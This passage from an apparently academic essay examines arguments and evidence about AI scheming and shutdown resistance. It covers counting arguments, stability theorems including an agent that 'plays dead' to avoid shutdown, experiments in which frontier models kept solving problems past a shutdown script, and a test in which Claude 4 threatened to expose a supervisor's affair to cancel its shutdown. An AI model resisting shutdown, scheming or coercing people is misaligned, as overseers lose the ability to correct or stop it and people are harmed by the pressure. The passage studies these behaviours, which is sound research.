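A similar dispute concerns scheming, in which an AI system behaves well during training so that it can pursue a different goal later. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, quote an argument set out by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith. On this argument, a system that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward in training, whereas a schemer can have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore more possible schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect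 training to produce one. Carlsmith finds a looser version more compelling: there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so without a reason to rule them out, we should take the possibility seriously.

Belrose and Pope reply with a parody. A network that generalizes must compute a fairly specific function, while one that only memorizes its training data can do anything on other inputs. There are more functions of the second kind, so by the parody's reasoning we should expect training to produce memorizers.

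They apply this to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. A function picked at random from all those that fit the examples would answer only about 5,000 of the remaining problems correctly, but the trained network generalized to new problems. Networks can also represent functions that generalize badly, though ordinary training avoids them. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to fail on data outside the training set, and these networks fitted the training data almost perfectly while doing no better than chance on the rest.

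Belrose and Pope attribute the error to the principle of indifference and conclude that, without it, there is little reason to expect scheming. Defenders of counting arguments reply that the parody should count networks or programs rather than functions, because many different networks or programs can compute the same function.

Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long. If the rule for addition takes up 200 bits and the other 800 have no effect, 2⁸⁰⁰ programs implement addition. A memorizing program might need 500 bits to store its examples and could use the other 500 for arbitrary answers to everything else, which gives 2⁵⁰⁰ programs. The memorizing programs can compute up to 2⁵⁰⁰ different functions and the addition programs compute only one, but there are 2³⁰⁰ times as many addition programs. Counting functions therefore predicts memorization, while counting programs predicts generalization.

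For a real network, the training process determines the right weights. Let x be the network's initial parameters, which engineers draw at random, together with any random choices during training, such as the order of the examples. Let T(x) be the parameters after training and F(T(x)) the function that the trained network computes. For any set A of functions,

P(A) = the probability of drawing an x for which F(T(x)) is in A.

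This is the measure that training induces on functions. In the addition example, it gives functions that generalize far more weight than the uniform measure does. Nobody has calculated how much weight it gives to schemers.

The success of ordinary networks on new problems doesn't settle that question, because a schemer, unlike a memorizer, would also succeed on new problems whenever it had a reason to behave well. Belrose and Pope also argue briefly that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle cues that it could now escape. This is the right kind of argument because it concerns the measure that training induces, but turning it into a probability would take much more evidence.

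Orbit majority has the same weakness as counting functions, because a training process that favours simple features won't weight all permutations equally.

### Nearness instead of counting

In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) start with an agent known not to resist shutdown and ask whether this stays true when its environment changes slightly. This approach doesn't need a distribution over goals.

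To say what "slightly" means, they define a distance between a state s in one decision process and a state s′ in another:

d(s, s′) = max over actions a of { c_R |R(s, a) − R′(s′, a)| + c_T W(P(s, a), P′(s′, a)) }.

R and R′ are the rewards, P and P′ are the probabilities of the next states, and the positive weights c_R and c_T add up to 1. W is the least total movement, measured as probability times distance, needed to turn one distribution over next states into the other. The distance between two states therefore depends on the distances between their next states, but the equation has exactly one solution. Two decision processes are close if every state in each has a close counterpart in the other.

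Suppose that in the original process, every policy within ε of optimal reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average. Gunter and colleagues prove that in every process close enough to the original, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches it in at most N + 1 steps, provided that no other state closely resembles shutdown.

The proviso is necessary because an agent might play dead. For example, it could enter a state in which it lies still, collects a reward of 0.001 per step and has a one-in-a-thousand chance per step of waking up. Real shutdown gives no reward and is permanent. If c_T = γ = 0.9 and the agent wakes up in a state at distance 1 from shutdown, the distance between playing dead and shutdown is only about 0.01. Redirecting every path to shutdown into this state therefore barely changes the environment, but the agent lies still for 1,000 steps on average and then carries on.

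Like the persistence result for hyperbolic periodic orbits, the theorem shows that a property survives small changes, not that it is common. Gunter and colleagues also describe a small change that makes any process "safe" by their definition. If we add a one-in-a-million chance of shutdown to every step, the agent shuts down within a million steps on average. Safe processes are therefore dense, but this is not very reassuring, because an agent can do a lot of damage in a million steps.

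Their second theorem concerns language models and similar systems. It fixes the policy instead of the reward function, so it applies even if the system has no goal. Each state includes an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the input inside the model. If the embeddings and transition probabilities change slightly, the probability of eventually shutting down can suddenly rise but can't suddenly drop.

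The theorem also limits how fast this probability can fall. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which shutdown is still possible. If one state counts as shutdown, a small enough change of size c lowers the probability by less than

c × (1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)).

For c = 0.0001, this is 1.1 percentage points if λ = 0.9. If λ = 0.99, it is 101 percentage points, which guarantees nothing.

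Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the permitted changes may be too small to be useful. They also expect the problem to get harder as models improve, because a more capable model can better distinguish tests from real use, so its embeddings of the two will be further apart. They ask only whether an agent eventually shuts down, so it could resist for a while first.

### Shutdown experiments

We can also test trained systems directly. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) ran what Thorstad, in his paper on the shutdown problem, considers the most comprehensive study. They gave 13 leading AI models a series of maths problems and had them run a command to get each new one. Partway through, the models learned that the next time they ran the command, a script would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems.

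The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown requests reduced the rate to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67 per cent when it was told that shutdown mattered even if it interrupted the task, and 2 per cent when it was told that the instruction took priority over all others.

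Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind followed up on this work in 2025. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained that the way to shut down was to keep calling for the next problem. It also disappeared when the models learned that their operators planned to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. If the models had been trying to preserve themselves, learning this should have given them more reason to resist. Confusion about the instructions, or a tendency to finish the task, seems to explain the original results better than self-preservation does.

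Thorstad also describes a less reassuring experiment, in which Claude 4 read fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Thorstad points out that Schlatter and colleagues tested only one task, that resisting shutdown in that task would have done no serious harm, and that most of the resistance that continued under clearer instructions came from a single model. The study does show that some leading models resisted shutdown in some circumstances, and that a plain instruction wasn't always enough to stop them.

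The rates don't estimate a share of reward functions. An added instruction cut GPT-5's rate from at least 88 per cent to zero without changing the model's parameters or the number of outcomes it could bring about. The 13 commercial models also aren't a random sample of possible goals, since companies train them by similar methods and for similar purposes. To estimate the measure that training induces, a researcher could train many networks by the same procedure from different random starting points and test each one. The result would still be only a share of the networks produced by one procedure, tested in one situation.

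Thorstad suggests a reason requests make such a difference. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down may convince an agent that carrying on would be harmful, or the agent may care about respecting the request itself. A count of reward functions leaves this out unless the states include whether anyone has made a request.

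Engineers can also design training to produce a particular attitude to shutdown. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to play small grid games in which they collect coins and can press a button to postpone shutdown. They rewarded agents for making short and long games equally likely, and for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly. Thorstad objects that splitting evenly between short and long games makes the agents less useful. For example, an agent that can collect one coin in a short game and two in a long one averages 1.5 coins, when it could always have collected two.

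For an agent that maximizes a fixed reward function, choosing evenly between two options is optimal only if they are equally valuable. Almost no reward functions make them equally valuable, but Cullen and colleagues' training still produced nearly even choices.
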